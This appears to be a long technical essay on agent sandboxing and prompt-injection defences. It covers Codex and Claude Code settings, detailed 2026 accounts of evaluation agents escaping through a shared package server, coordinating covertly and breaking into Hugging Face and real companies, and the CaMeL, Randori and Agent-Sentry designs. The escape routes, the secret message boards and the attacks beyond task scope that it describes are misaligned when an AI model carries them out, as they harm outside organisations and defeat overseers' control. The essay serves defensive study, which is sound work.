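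Remote MCP servers don't run on the user's computer, so they can't directly access its files, but their owners can change what they do at any time. A company can inspect a local server's code and keep using the same version, whereas a remote server that was harmless when the company approved it may behave differently a month later. Anthropic repeatedly reviews the servers in its own directory and advises testing any others with fake data first.

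### Codex and its defaults

OpenAI's Codex solves much the same problem as Claude Code with similar technology, using Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap plus seccomp on Linux. The two differ most in their default settings.

| | Claude Code | Codex on the user's computer |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox at first use | Off | On |
| Where commands can write in the sandbox | The project and a temporary folder, except for some protected paths | The project and temporary folders, except for some protected paths |
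| What they can read | Most of the computer | Most of the computer |
| Network | Through a proxy, with no domains approved at first | Off |
| Native Windows | No sandbox | A sandbox that OpenAI built |

In Codex, the protected paths include the folders `.git` and `.codex`, which can contain commands or settings that take effect outside the sandbox. OpenAI explains that Windows had no ready equivalent of Seatbelt or bubblewrap, so the company had to build more of the Windows sandbox itself. Anthropic's reasoning about custom software suggests that this version deserves the closest inspection.

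Codex has three built-in profiles for commands, listed in OpenAI's *Permissions*. The `:read-only` profile allows no changes to files, `:workspace` allows them in the project and temporary folders, and `:danger-full-access` removes the sandbox. Codex defaults to `:workspace` in a Git project. It recommends read-only access in a folder without version control, where a bad edit is harder to reverse.

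Users can also write their own profiles, which mark each path as "read", "write" or "deny". A rule for a more specific path overrides a rule for a broader one. If two rules cover the same path, "deny" takes precedence over "write", and "write" over "read". For example, a company could make a project writable but deny access to every file ending in `.env`, where developers often store passwords.

The network settings are easier to get wrong. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two switches in the older configuration, one for network access and one for a proxy that enforces a list of domains:

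| Network access | Proxy | Result for commands |
|---|---|---|
| Off | On or off | No network |
| On | Off | Any destination |
| On | On | Only destinations that the rules permit |

A developer who needs to download one package may turn on the first switch and forget the second. The command can then contact any server and still read most of the disk, so it could leak an SSH key. For its own staff, OpenAI allows expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

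Codex keeps approvals separate from the sandbox. A user can turn off all approval prompts and keep the sandbox's limits, in which case a command that needs more access fails. With prompts on, Codex asks before it uses the network or edits files outside the project, and the model can request more access during a session. A second agent can review these requests in place of the user, which saves time but leaves the decision to allow access beyond the sandbox to a model that can make mistakes.

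Codex also requires approval for any MCP tool that its publisher marks as destructive. But Trofimov and Novikov found that publishers often leave such hints out, and an unmarked tool that deletes invoices wouldn't trigger this rule.

Codex handles web search separately, and by default it uses an index that OpenAI maintains instead of loading live pages. An attacker can't change a page in that index just before the agent reads it, though the index may already contain malicious pages. The index should also close the route that `get_webpage` left open, because looking up an address in it doesn't send a request to the attacker's site.

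The cloud version of Codex begins with a set-up phase that has network access and any passwords needed to install software. Codex then deletes the passwords and starts the agent, which is offline unless the user allows otherwise. An injected instruction can't make the agent reveal a deleted password, but a malicious package might still steal one during set-up, when both the passwords and the network are available.

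## OpenAI's 2026 test environment: a sandbox with a shared package server

The cloud version of Codex installs the software an agent needs, then takes the agent offline. In the environment where OpenAI trained and tested its research models, agents could install software packages from a server inside the company at any point in a task. In July 2026, agents reached the internet through that server and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

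### The environment as designed

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which a model has to exploit a software flaw. OpenAI uses the benchmark to measure hacking ability, so it had switched off the filters that normally block such work. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of what followed, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers use in a more restricted form, did some of it.

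OpenAI describes the set-up in the technical report it published on 26 August. Each run had its own container, with tools such as a shell, Python and a package installer. OpenAI controlled the network separately from the container. Containers were not supposed to contact public package registries, so the installer got packages from Artifactory, JFrog's package server, which OpenAI ran itself. Artifactory fetched packages from the public registries and kept copies. Some workloads could also read web pages through a separate service with central rules.

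This design was sensible because it gave agents the software they needed without a direct connection to the internet, and because installation didn't depend on outside websites being available. In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) called the environment "highly isolated" and said package installation was the only use of the network.

The package server had its own internet access, which it needed to fetch packages. Many workloads logged in to it with the same credential, which let agents write files as well as download them.

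### A package server that held state

By purpose, a package installer is a retrieval tool, because it brings in software that someone else wrote. In the earlier notation, the server's m is its collection of stored files. A server that many agents can read and write shares one m among all of them:

agent A's call: new m = m + A's note

agent B's call: output = A's note

On 12 May 2026, an agent in a training run needed a file that its task referred to but didn't provide. It left a note on the server, "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents began finding such notes the next day and added their own, and the server became a message board. The shared credential already allowed this, so the agents didn't need a flaw in the software.

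METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that Artifactory doesn't keep its users' activity separate, so agents could notice which packages others were installing. METR, which evaluates AI models, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. It counted roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

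These figures are approximate. The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and over a thousand very long transcripts, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. The scale is still clear enough. OpenAI had meant to keep the 1,200 agents apart, but one shared, writable server connected all 719,400 pairs of them.

The board also persisted between runs. Each new run started with an empty context and a fresh container, but an agent that found the board could continue where others had stopped. The notes disappeared when OpenAI rebuilt the server in early July, but within days agents found another way to leave messages, using only the access they needed to install packages.

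Training probably contributed to this. The research model had been in training while the first board existed, and OpenAI later found that the more serious forms of unauthorised communication had increased during one of its training runs. Deleting the server's files didn't remove whatever the model had learned, because a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, can also hold state, as can the connection, the server, the context and the outside world.

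### From the first notes to the intrusion

Agents found previously unknown flaws in the package server and got out to the internet through it. The main events of 2026 were:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first request for help on the server |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the server; around this time, an OpenAI team notices the message board and the internet access |
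| 26 June | Agents gain administrator rights on the server |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff trace it to ExploitGym but advise that the run needn't stop |
| 4–6 July | The server fails under the agents' activity; OpenAI rebuilds it and removes the shared credential from new workloads |
| 7 July | Hacking evaluations resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board |
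| 10 July | An agent finds 14 Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed in a public dataset, and shares them |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion, without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to stop the evaluation and connect it to the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

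At Hugging Face, the agents ran code on 41 production workers, which are programs that process datasets, and took full control of at least one of the machines running them. They collected credentials for the company's cloud accounts, private network and messaging system, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also opened a draft change to one repository, but the change never reached the live product.

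The damage to customers was much smaller. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's later account that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, which seemed to concern ExploitGym and CyberGym, a related benchmark. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, and says the company checked its published software and found it clean. The agents also used exposed credentials for four accounts at other services. Inside OpenAI, they gained administrator control of a research cluster, a group of connected machines, but OpenAI found no effect on customer data.

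Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, with a system that uses a language model to sort security alerts. OpenAI's alert came on 19 July, six days after the intrusion ended, and concerned agents' activity inside OpenAI. The connection became clear when OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials.

OpenAI had received several warnings by then. A team had seen the message board in late May, and responders came across it again in June. But the leaders who handled the server failure on 5 July didn't know about the board or understand what it meant. They treated the server as compromised, repaired it and restarted the tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) accepts that some of these signals should have led to an earlier response.

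### Reach through intermediaries

A small graph shows why blocking the sandbox's own internet connection wasn't enough. An arrow from one place to another means that the first can send requests to the second:

sandbox → package server → internet

The design doesn't allow the sandbox to connect directly to the internet, and on 9 July OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent's attempt to do so. The agent then got out through the package server. A rule about the sandbox's own connections covers only the first step of any route out, but an agent's reach also depends on what the machines it connects to can reach.

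How far each chain extends depends on what the service in the middle will do. The Cowork leak showed that permitting a service permits all its functions. Here the agents also made the service do things it should have refused, so its intended functions didn't limit them either:

reach if the server works as intended = the packages it supplies

reach if an agent controls the server = everything the server can contact

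The second line is the safer one to plan for in a test of hacking ability, since the agents are there to find flaws in software. The server became a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler, because agents without internet access got it to use its own access for them.

After reaching the internet, the agents took over an application that a customer was hosting with the cloud company Modal, and worked on Hugging Face from inside it. Modal's own platform stayed intact, but each service the agents took over let them use its connections too.

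The same server also formed a path from one sandbox to another. OpenAI could have cut the graph in several places, with different results:

| Change | Path to the internet | Path between agents | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the package server | Closed | Closed | Agents can use only software installed beforehand |
| Take the server offline | Closed, unless the server can reach another machine that is online | Open | Someone has to choose the packages in advance |
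| Give each run its own server | Open | Closed at the server, but agents can still meet on the internet | Many more servers to maintain |
| Let agents download but not upload | Open | Narrower, because a shared cache may still reveal activity | Small, since installing a package requires no uploads |

Making the server read-only would probably have been the easiest change. It would have stopped the first notes but not necessarily the escape, because a read-only service can still make requests on an agent's behalf, as `get_webpage` does.

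### Tasks that no model had solved

In OpenAI's own tests before the incident, no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These were 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. If D is the number of tasks discussed, then

share of unsolved tasks discussed = 0.93 D / 198

share of other tasks discussed = 0.07 D / 700

The first share is about 47 times the second for any value of D. Agents rarely appeared on the board if other models had solved their tasks.

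Some of the 198 tasks may just be very hard. Others are impossible because they require the agent to exploit a flaw in a way that doesn't work. METR adds that the benchmark's developers didn't intend any tasks to be impossible, and that it isn't always easy to tell in advance which ones are. An agent with an impossible task could stop and report the problem, keep trying until its time ran out, or look for another way to get a passing score. OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up, and that an agent could be more likely to join the board the more it reasoned.

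These two factors are hard to separate, because an agent stuck on an impossible task also reasons for longer. The figures suggest that removing the 198 tasks would have taken away most of the motive for the intrusion, but they don't show that this would have prevented it.

METR concludes that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI had said in July that they did it to get the solutions. The agents could already produce the expected answer for any task, but they had read ExploitGym's paper and believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check this, so the intrusion didn't improve their scores.

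### OpenAI's changes

On 20 July, OpenAI blocked all outgoing network traffic from these workloads. It later removed the package server from the environment altogether. The longer-term design has three main parts:

- **Virtual machines:** high-risk or untrusted code from a model must run in one.
- **Two network layers:** one set of controls applies at the sandbox and an independent set applies to the whole cluster.
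- **Hardened supporting services:** OpenAI isolates, restricts or replaces any service that a sandbox can still contact.

Virtual machines address a weakness that appeared on 9 July, when two agents separately gained full control of the machine running their container. Virtual machines alone wouldn't have closed the other route, through the package server, because a program in a virtual machine can send a request to a permitted server as easily as one in a container.

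A second network layer helps only if it doesn't fail for the same reason as the first. If the layers fail with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and the failures are independent, then

chance that both fail = p₁ × p₂

If two layers fail independently, and each fails once in 100 attacks, both would fail together once in 10,000. But if one administrator account can switch off both, an agent that takes over that account defeats both at once, and the chance may be close to one in 100 again. This concern is realistic because the agents that controlled OpenAI's research cluster on 19 July had created new connections to the public internet. OpenAI has therefore added controls to prevent workloads and compromised services from changing their own network limits.

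High-risk workloads are no longer allowed to reach the internet directly or through another service, except for a cached web service that some tasks need. That service is also an intermediary. If it can fetch live pages, it gives agents an indirect path to the internet, and OpenAI has to assume that an agent will look for a way to misuse it.

OpenAI now also monitors the written reasoning of models in these tests. It estimates that its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the intrusion. The estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitor after the incident with examples of this kind of behaviour. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, which didn't happen in June. For the most serious alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

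### A connection left open by mistake

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own hacking tests for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company examined 141,006 runs and found six, across three incidents, in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems. All six involved an environment belonging to Irregular, a company that runs such tests for Anthropic. Claude was told in its prompt that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the internet connection was on because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

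In the first incident, the fictional target had the same name as a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach the fictional target and attacked the real company in four runs, obtaining credentials and access to several hundred rows of its data. In the second, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company whose credentials Claude then used. In the third, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 addresses and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

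The affected organisations that Anthropic could reach hadn't noticed the incidents. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts its search had missed. It involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

The connection was already open in these cases, so Claude didn't have to break out of anything. A simple check from inside the sandbox before the tests began, such as trying to load a web page, would have revealed it.

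Anthropic's measures in August went further than that check. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company paused outside tests of unreleased models and some of its own tests, and moved its high-risk hacking tests to stronger sandboxes. It also added a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. If the classifier finds either, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

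Partners that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards must now follow a set of rules. By default, a sandbox should connect only to the model, and the partner should verify this before every evaluation. The model should first try to escape under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. Partners should also confirm that each task has a solution.

Anthropic recommends that prompts say "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access." If the connection is on by mistake, the first instruction still applies, but the second sentence is false, and a model that believes it may think a real website is part of the exercise.

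### A connection left open on purpose

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident in the same month, although its network was set up as intended. Its agents had to solve a hacking challenge in a simulated network and had open internet access so they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

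In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to put pressure on the maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm but said several cases came close to causing it. Its security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped every run within an hour.

By these counts, nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%) included such actions. This isn't a reliable rate for the model, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages and reusable accounts on GitHub, and later agents found and used them. GitHub played the same role here as the package server did at OpenAI, so separate sandboxes didn't isolate the agents from each other.

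AISI's virtual machines held, and no agent tried to escape from them. The sandbox protected AISI's other systems from the agents, but it wasn't designed to protect the rest of the world. The three cases call for different checks:

| Case | Intended access | What went wrong with the boundary | A check that could have revealed the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Packages only | Agents broke it | A supervised attempt to break out, including through the package server |
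| Anthropic and Irregular | No internet | It was missing | Loading a web page from inside the sandbox |
| AISI | Open internet | Nothing; the connection was permitted | A list of what an agent could do to outsiders with that connection |

OpenAI's case also partly fits the last row. The agents broke a boundary to reach the internet, but they used access that OpenAI had given them for their first message board.

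AISI now plans to control its agents' network access in more detail, monitor evaluations as they run, and require a reason for each use of the internet. Anthropic went further in October, when it suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

### Configuration and behaviour

In July, Anthropic judged its incidents to be "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The main argument for this is that Claude had good reason to believe it was in a simulation and had been instructed to attack. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* similarly attributes the problem to how companies supply and run evaluations, noting that all four incidents happened in one partner's tests. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* also warns against treating what the surrounding system permitted as something the models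 did.

The incidents all came from one partner, which shows where a connection was open but not whether a well-behaved model would have used it in the same way. Claude's reasoning is better evidence on that question. Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four runs that the company was real, but continued each time. Mythos 5 noted that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks gave the year as 2026.

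Anthropic has since changed its assessment. By the end of August, it blamed poor operational security, the models' motivated reasoning, and their willingness to cause harm for the sake of a narrow task. According to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, Anthropic concedes in its September report that its July account relied too heavily on Claude's statements about what it believed. For the new assessment, researchers reran parts of the transcripts and examined the model's internal activity.

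Anthropic also tested one possible cause by training a model on 80 real training environments where cheating could earn a high score. In simulations of the summer's incidents, the resulting model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. It did so more than the same model before this training and more than several of Anthropic's public models. This is good evidence that rewarding cheating can produce such behaviour, though not that it caused these incidents.

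The case against the models is stronger at OpenAI, where nobody had left a connection open and the agents got out only by exploiting previously unknown flaws in the package server. One agent wrote in its reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was "potentially outside intended scope" but continued. Others read the message board, called the attack unethical and left. Agents in the same environment acted differently, so the environment can't fully explain their behavior.

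Behaviour also depends on the set-up. In OpenAI's later experiments, running the models with ChatGPT's usual harness and instructions could cut their tendency to attack systems outside the task by a factor of more than 100. AISI hadn't told its agents to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs a faulty prompt led them to think the task had no legitimate solution. But some agents that had everything they needed for the intended solution still went beyond it.

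The two explanations lead to different remedies, training the model and closing the network, and Anthropic's figures support using both. Its first search found six harmful runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Training that made such behaviour ten times rarer would be a large improvement, but about one run in 235,000 would still be harmful, and developers run many of these tests. A closed network stops those remaining runs as long as it stays closed. With agents as capable and persistent as OpenAI's, whether it stays closed depends partly on how hard they try to open it.

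## CaMeL: permissions attached to data instead of ambient access

Even a perfectly enforced network limit doesn't prevent misuse of the tools an agent is allowed to use. If the invoice company lets its agent send email, the sandbox has to let messages out, whether they carry an invoice to the accountant or a salary list to a stranger. Tallam and Miller (2025) make this point in *Operationalizing CaMeL* about gVisor and similar sandboxes, which confine harmful code but don't prevent misuse of a permitted function. Catching the salary list would require checking where the message's contents came from and who may read them.

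*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) presents a design for such a check called CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning". A typical agent chooses each tool call after reading everything so far, including untrusted text. In CaMeL, a model plans all the calls before any untrusted text arrives, and ordinary software tracks each piece of data until it reaches a tool.

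### A plan made before any reading

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the design with an example in which a user, here called Ana, asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting. The meeting notes contain both Bob's address and the document's name. CaMeL uses two models and an interpreter, a program that runs code line by line.

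The planning model receives Ana's request and the descriptions of the tools, but none of her files. It writes a program in a restricted form of Python, roughly like this:

```
notes = find_file("meeting notes")
address = ask_quarantined("Bob's email address", notes, type="email")
title = ask_quarantined("document Bob asked for", notes, type="text")
document = fetch_file(title)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
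```

The quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the notes and extracts the address and the title. If someone has hidden "forward every file to me" in the notes, the model can at worst return a wrong address or title. The planning model never sees the notes or the extracted values, so the hidden text can't add a step to the program.

The interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its sources and permitted readers. Before each tool call, it applies that tool's policy, which is a rule written in code.

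Willison had proposed the two models in 2023, but without the labels. Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out that a planted instruction could still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address. The program would then run as planned and send the document to the attacker.

### Sending Bob his document

When the interpreter computes a new value from values a and b, it combines their labels:

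sources(new value) = sources(a) ∪ sources(b)

readers(new value) = readers(a) ∩ readers(b)

Suppose Ana shares the notes with Bob and Carol, and the document, a budget, only with Bob. By the last line of the program, the labels are:

| Value | Sources | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| `notes` | Notes file | Ana, Bob, Carol |
| `address` | Notes file, through the quarantined model | Ana, Bob, Carol |
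| `title` | Notes file, through the quarantined model | Ana, Bob, Carol |
| `document` | Company drive, chosen by a title from the notes | Ana, Bob |

A simple policy for `send_email` would be:

allow if address ∈ readers(document); otherwise ask Ana

The result depends on what the notes contain:

| Notes | Recipient | Readers of the attachment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Bob | Ana, Bob | Sent |
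| An attacker has replaced Bob's address | A stranger | Ana, Bob | Ana has to approve |
| An attacker has replaced the title with the salary list | Bob | Ana | Ana has to approve |
| An attacker has replaced the title with last year's budget | Bob | Ana, Bob | Sent, although it is the wrong file |

In the last case, Bob receives a file he could already open, so nothing leaks, but he may work from the wrong figures. The policy protects confidentiality but does little for accuracy. It also blocks some legitimate requests. If Ana had never shared the budget with Bob, perhaps because she meant to do so by emailing it, the interpreter would stop her request.

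Willison describes a different policy, which allows an email only if the recipient is trusted. If Bob were one of Ana's trusted contacts, that policy would let the salary list through, so the protection depends on which policy someone writes.

### Labels and Hardy's capabilities

Debenedetti and colleagues call these labels capabilities, but Hardy's capability is like a key to a file, whereas CaMeL's label is more like a distribution list attached to a document. A program gains no authority by holding a labelled value, and the interpreter checks the label only when the program tries to use the value.

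A program that collects capabilities can do more, but in CaMeL a value computed from several others can usually be shared with fewer people, because only people allowed to read all of the original values may read the result.

The email tool keeps its ambient access and could write to anyone from Ana's account if there were no check in front of it. Unlike Hardy's compiler, CaMeL's interpreter records where each value came from. Here, it records that the recipient came from the notes, not from Ana.

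This approach, known as information-flow control, is much older than language-model agents. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) connects it to capabilities by treating a capability as a label for trusted origin, which a tool can require before it acts.

### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo, the usual test for such designs, has 97 ordinary user tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, Slack, a bank and a travel service. It also has 35 attacker goals, which researchers plant as instructions in the text that tools return. The tools change the simulated environment, so a program can check whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's goal.

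In the 2025 results, CaMeL with GPT-4o completed 53.6% of the ordinary tasks, and no attack succeeded. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, compare this with their own run of GPT-4o without a defence, which completed 83.0% of the tasks but carried out the attacker's goal in 57.7% of attacked cases. They couldn't fully reproduce CaMeL's results, so the 29-point gap in task completion is approximate. CaMeL also used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens.

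Those attacks used fixed wording. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, had a language model rewrite each attack over six rounds, using only information about which attempts had succeeded. They tested newer models on the bank, Slack and travel tasks:

| Test and model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Successful attacks, no defence | Successful attacks, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
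| 2025 results, GPT-4o | 83.0% | 53.6% | 57.7% | 0% |
| Ma and colleagues, GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% | 52.6% | 8.7% | 1.8% |
| Ma and colleagues, DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 89.5% | 38.6% | 16.5% | 0.5% |
| Ma and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% | 40.4% | 1.8% | 0.5% |

The few attacks recorded as successful against CaMeL were all in the travel tasks, and they may not be real failures. Garby and colleagues describe a case from CaMeL's original evaluation in which the agent quoted a hotel review word for word, and AgentDojo's text matching counted the quotation as a successful attack.

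The security result has held up in independent tests, but CaMeL often completes a smaller share of tasks than it did in 2025. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against an adapted version of CaMeL, which completed 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks.

Part of the loss comes from planning ahead, and better models reduce it. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran CaMeL without any policies on AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks for teams of agents. The task completion rate was 21.6 percentage points lower on average across five models, but only 13.4 points lower with the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

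The policies reduce task completion more, and a stronger model can't easily avoid this. On AgentDojo's bank tasks, Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL with GPT-5.2 completed 66.7% of tasks with its policy checks off and 37.5% with them on. The restrictions made many tasks impossible. For example, one task asks the agent to pay a bill described in a file, so the account number has to come from that file, which a strict policy forbids.

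With a strong model, CaMeL's extra protection may not seem worth the overhead. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL in tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues. A filter might also add less overhead. Bhagwatkar and colleagues used a model to remove suspicious text from tool results, which stopped every attack on GPT-4o while the agent still completed 74.1% of tasks.

But these results are mostly for fixed attacks, and filters can do much worse when attackers adapt. PIGuard, a filter that Ma and colleagues tested with GPT-4o-mini, blocked every fixed attack but let 28.0% of the rewritten ones succeed. With the same model, CaMeL stopped them all. Its plan doesn't depend on recognising an attack, so better wording gives the attacker little advantage. The protection is probably worth its drawbacks for an agent that can make payments, and much less so for one that only searches public websites.

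### Policies and fixed plans

Someone has to write a policy for every tool and keep it up to date. Tallam and Miller warn that a company with hundreds of tools may end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules. Willison, who has two decades of experience in application security, still finds such rules hard to think through and doubts that ordinary users will be able to.

Asking the user for approval is easy, but people who see too many requests stop reading them, as Anthropic suspected Claude Code's users did. Tallam and Miller suggest asking only when the risk justifies it. Read-only calls would need only a basic check, changes to the user's own files would need a quick confirmation, and payments or outgoing email would need the full check with stronger approval.

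Fixed plans cause a different problem, because the planning model has to write code for a tool's result before seeing one. Researchers therefore first add the format of each tool's result to its description, which takes a modest amount of work once per tool. Knowing the format doesn't help when the next step depends on what the text means. For example, a checkout page may tell the agent to log in first, or a colleague's email may contain the actual assignment.

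*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) includes 60 tasks that require a change of plan. GPT-4o completed 53.3% of them without a defence, but no model tested completed any with CaMeL. No attack on CaMeL succeeded either, but the same would be true of an agent that did nothing. Only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require a change of plan, so its results overstate how useful CaMeL would be for open-ended work.

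CaMeL prevents text from adding steps to a program, but text can still determine which of the existing steps run. In Garby and colleagues' tests, one task asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. CaMeL's planning model wrote a loop with a branch for each tool, and the file determined which branch ran. With the policy checks off, an attacker who could edit the file could still choose the agent's actions.

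Narrower plans have this weakness too. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which adapts the design to agents that operate a computer, an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice got past the defences. Planning used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent, while a version based on another design, FIDES, used 29.6 times as many because it called the planner again at every step with the full history.

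### False text with a correct label

Suppose a fraudster replaces the account number in a supplier's invoice, and Ana asks the agent to pay it. The label correctly records that the number came from the invoice, but a genuine number would have the same label. A policy can refuse all account numbers from files, or ask Ana each time, but it can't determine whether a number is genuine.

Summaries have the same weakness. If the meeting notes falsely state that Bob approved a contract, the quarantined model may repeat this in its summary, and Ana may act on it. The interpreter could mark the summary as based on outside text, but Ana would still have to check the facts elsewhere.

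### Leaks through the program and between agents

The labels also have to follow information that moves indirectly. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter can miss a classic leak, which looks roughly like this:

```
rich = True
tmp = True
if balance > threshold: tmp = False
if tmp: rich = False
if rich: send_email(outsider, "rich!")
```

If the balance is above the threshold, `tmp` becomes false and the interpreter labels it secret. The fourth line then does nothing, so `rich` stays true and keeps its public label. The email goes out and reveals that the balance is above the threshold. If the balance is low, `rich` becomes false and no email is sent.

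An attacker can't simply insert this program, because the planning model doesn't read the attacker's text. The example is more relevant to how strong CaMeL's guarantee is than to practical attacks.

A related leak comes from retries. When a program fails, CaMeL asks the planning model for another, and whether a policy blocked the previous attempt can depend on a secret. Each attempt can reveal one bit, so enough attempts can reveal the whole secret.

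Garby and colleagues built an agent, Randori, on an interpreter whose security guarantee they proved with a proof checker. The theorem covers every program the agent can write. If a program uses no explicit exception, secret data can't affect its public results, except possibly through whether the program finishes. Randori first practises on artificial data, where it can retry without revealing anything real, before running its program on the user's account. Its planner can also "endorse" a value in advance, for example by accepting an account number from a named file.

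With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 75% of the bank tasks with its checks on, twice CaMeL's share. Attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs across three models. In both, the attacker had replaced the contents of a payment file that the user told the agent to follow. Without endorsement, Randori blocked this attack but completed fewer ordinary tasks.

Labels can also get lost between agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues gave three agents their own copies of CaMeL and asked the main one to send a coworker a summary of job applications on Slack. The database contained an instruction to email the data to an outsider. The main agent correctly treated the summary as untrusted, then included it in its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent's planning model treated the whole request as coming from its user and added a step to its program to email the data to the outsider.

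The fix splits each request that one agent sends another into a trusted message and a separate set of labelled values, which the receiving planner can't read. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL alone, and none with the fix added. CaMeL accounts for most of the reduction, but a company that relies on a guarantee needs both.

### Agent-Sentry and other looser checks

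Other designs keep the ordinary agent loop and check where each tool call's arguments came from. ROPE, from 2026, accepts a sensitive argument only if its value traces back to the user. In Ma and colleagues' tests with GPT-5.4-mini, ROPE completed 66.7% of tasks and CaMeL completed 52.6%. Adaptive attacks succeeded 1.8% of the time against each. The two papers share a lead author, so an independent test would be useful.

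Sequeira and Iqbal (2026), in *Agent-Sentry*, go further and learn the limits from earlier runs, so nobody has to write policies. Their system records the data provenance of each argument, meaning where its value came from and whether the agent copied, derived or generated it. Together, these records form a graph of how data moved between calls. Before an action such as a payment, Agent-Sentry uses up to three checks:

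1. A classifier compares the pattern of calls and sources with earlier normal and attacked runs. It allows the action, blocks it or passes it on as unclear.
2. If the action is unclear, the system looks up sensitive values, such as account numbers, in a list from earlier normal runs. It allows known values if their sources are trusted or it can verify them.
3. If the action is still unclear, a language model compares it with the user's request and short excerpts from the text involved.

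The last check handled 3.1% of decisions in the main test, so the system rarely needs another model call. On runs from AgentDojo and AgentDyn, Agent-Sentry blocked 94.3% of the attacks that had succeeded and allowed about 95% of normal runs.

These percentages aren't directly comparable with CaMeL's, because the 95% is the share of normal runs that Agent-Sentry let through, not the share of attempted tasks that the agent completed. If an agent completes 80% of its tasks without a defence, it would complete about 76% with Agent-Sentry, and an attack success rate of 20% would fall to about 1.1%. Agent-Sentry reduces usefulness much less than CaMeL does, but its protection is somewhat weaker.

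The protection may be weaker still against a determined attacker. Sequeira and Iqbal replayed recorded runs, so attackers couldn't adjust to the defence. The agent also reports the sources of its arguments, and a misled agent may report them wrongly. Agent-Sentry partly compensates by searching untrusted text for an argument's value, which works best when the agent copied the value exactly.

| | CaMeL | Randori | Agent-Sentry |
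|---|---|---|---|
| When the agent plans | Before reading | Before reading, after practice on artificial data | As it goes |
| What records the sources | The interpreter | The interpreter | The agent, with some checks |
| What decides | Written policies | Written policies and endorsements | Earlier runs, known values and a model |
| Fake invoice that looks genuine | Stopped only by refusing or questioning payments from files | Can succeed if the planner endorses the file | May succeed |

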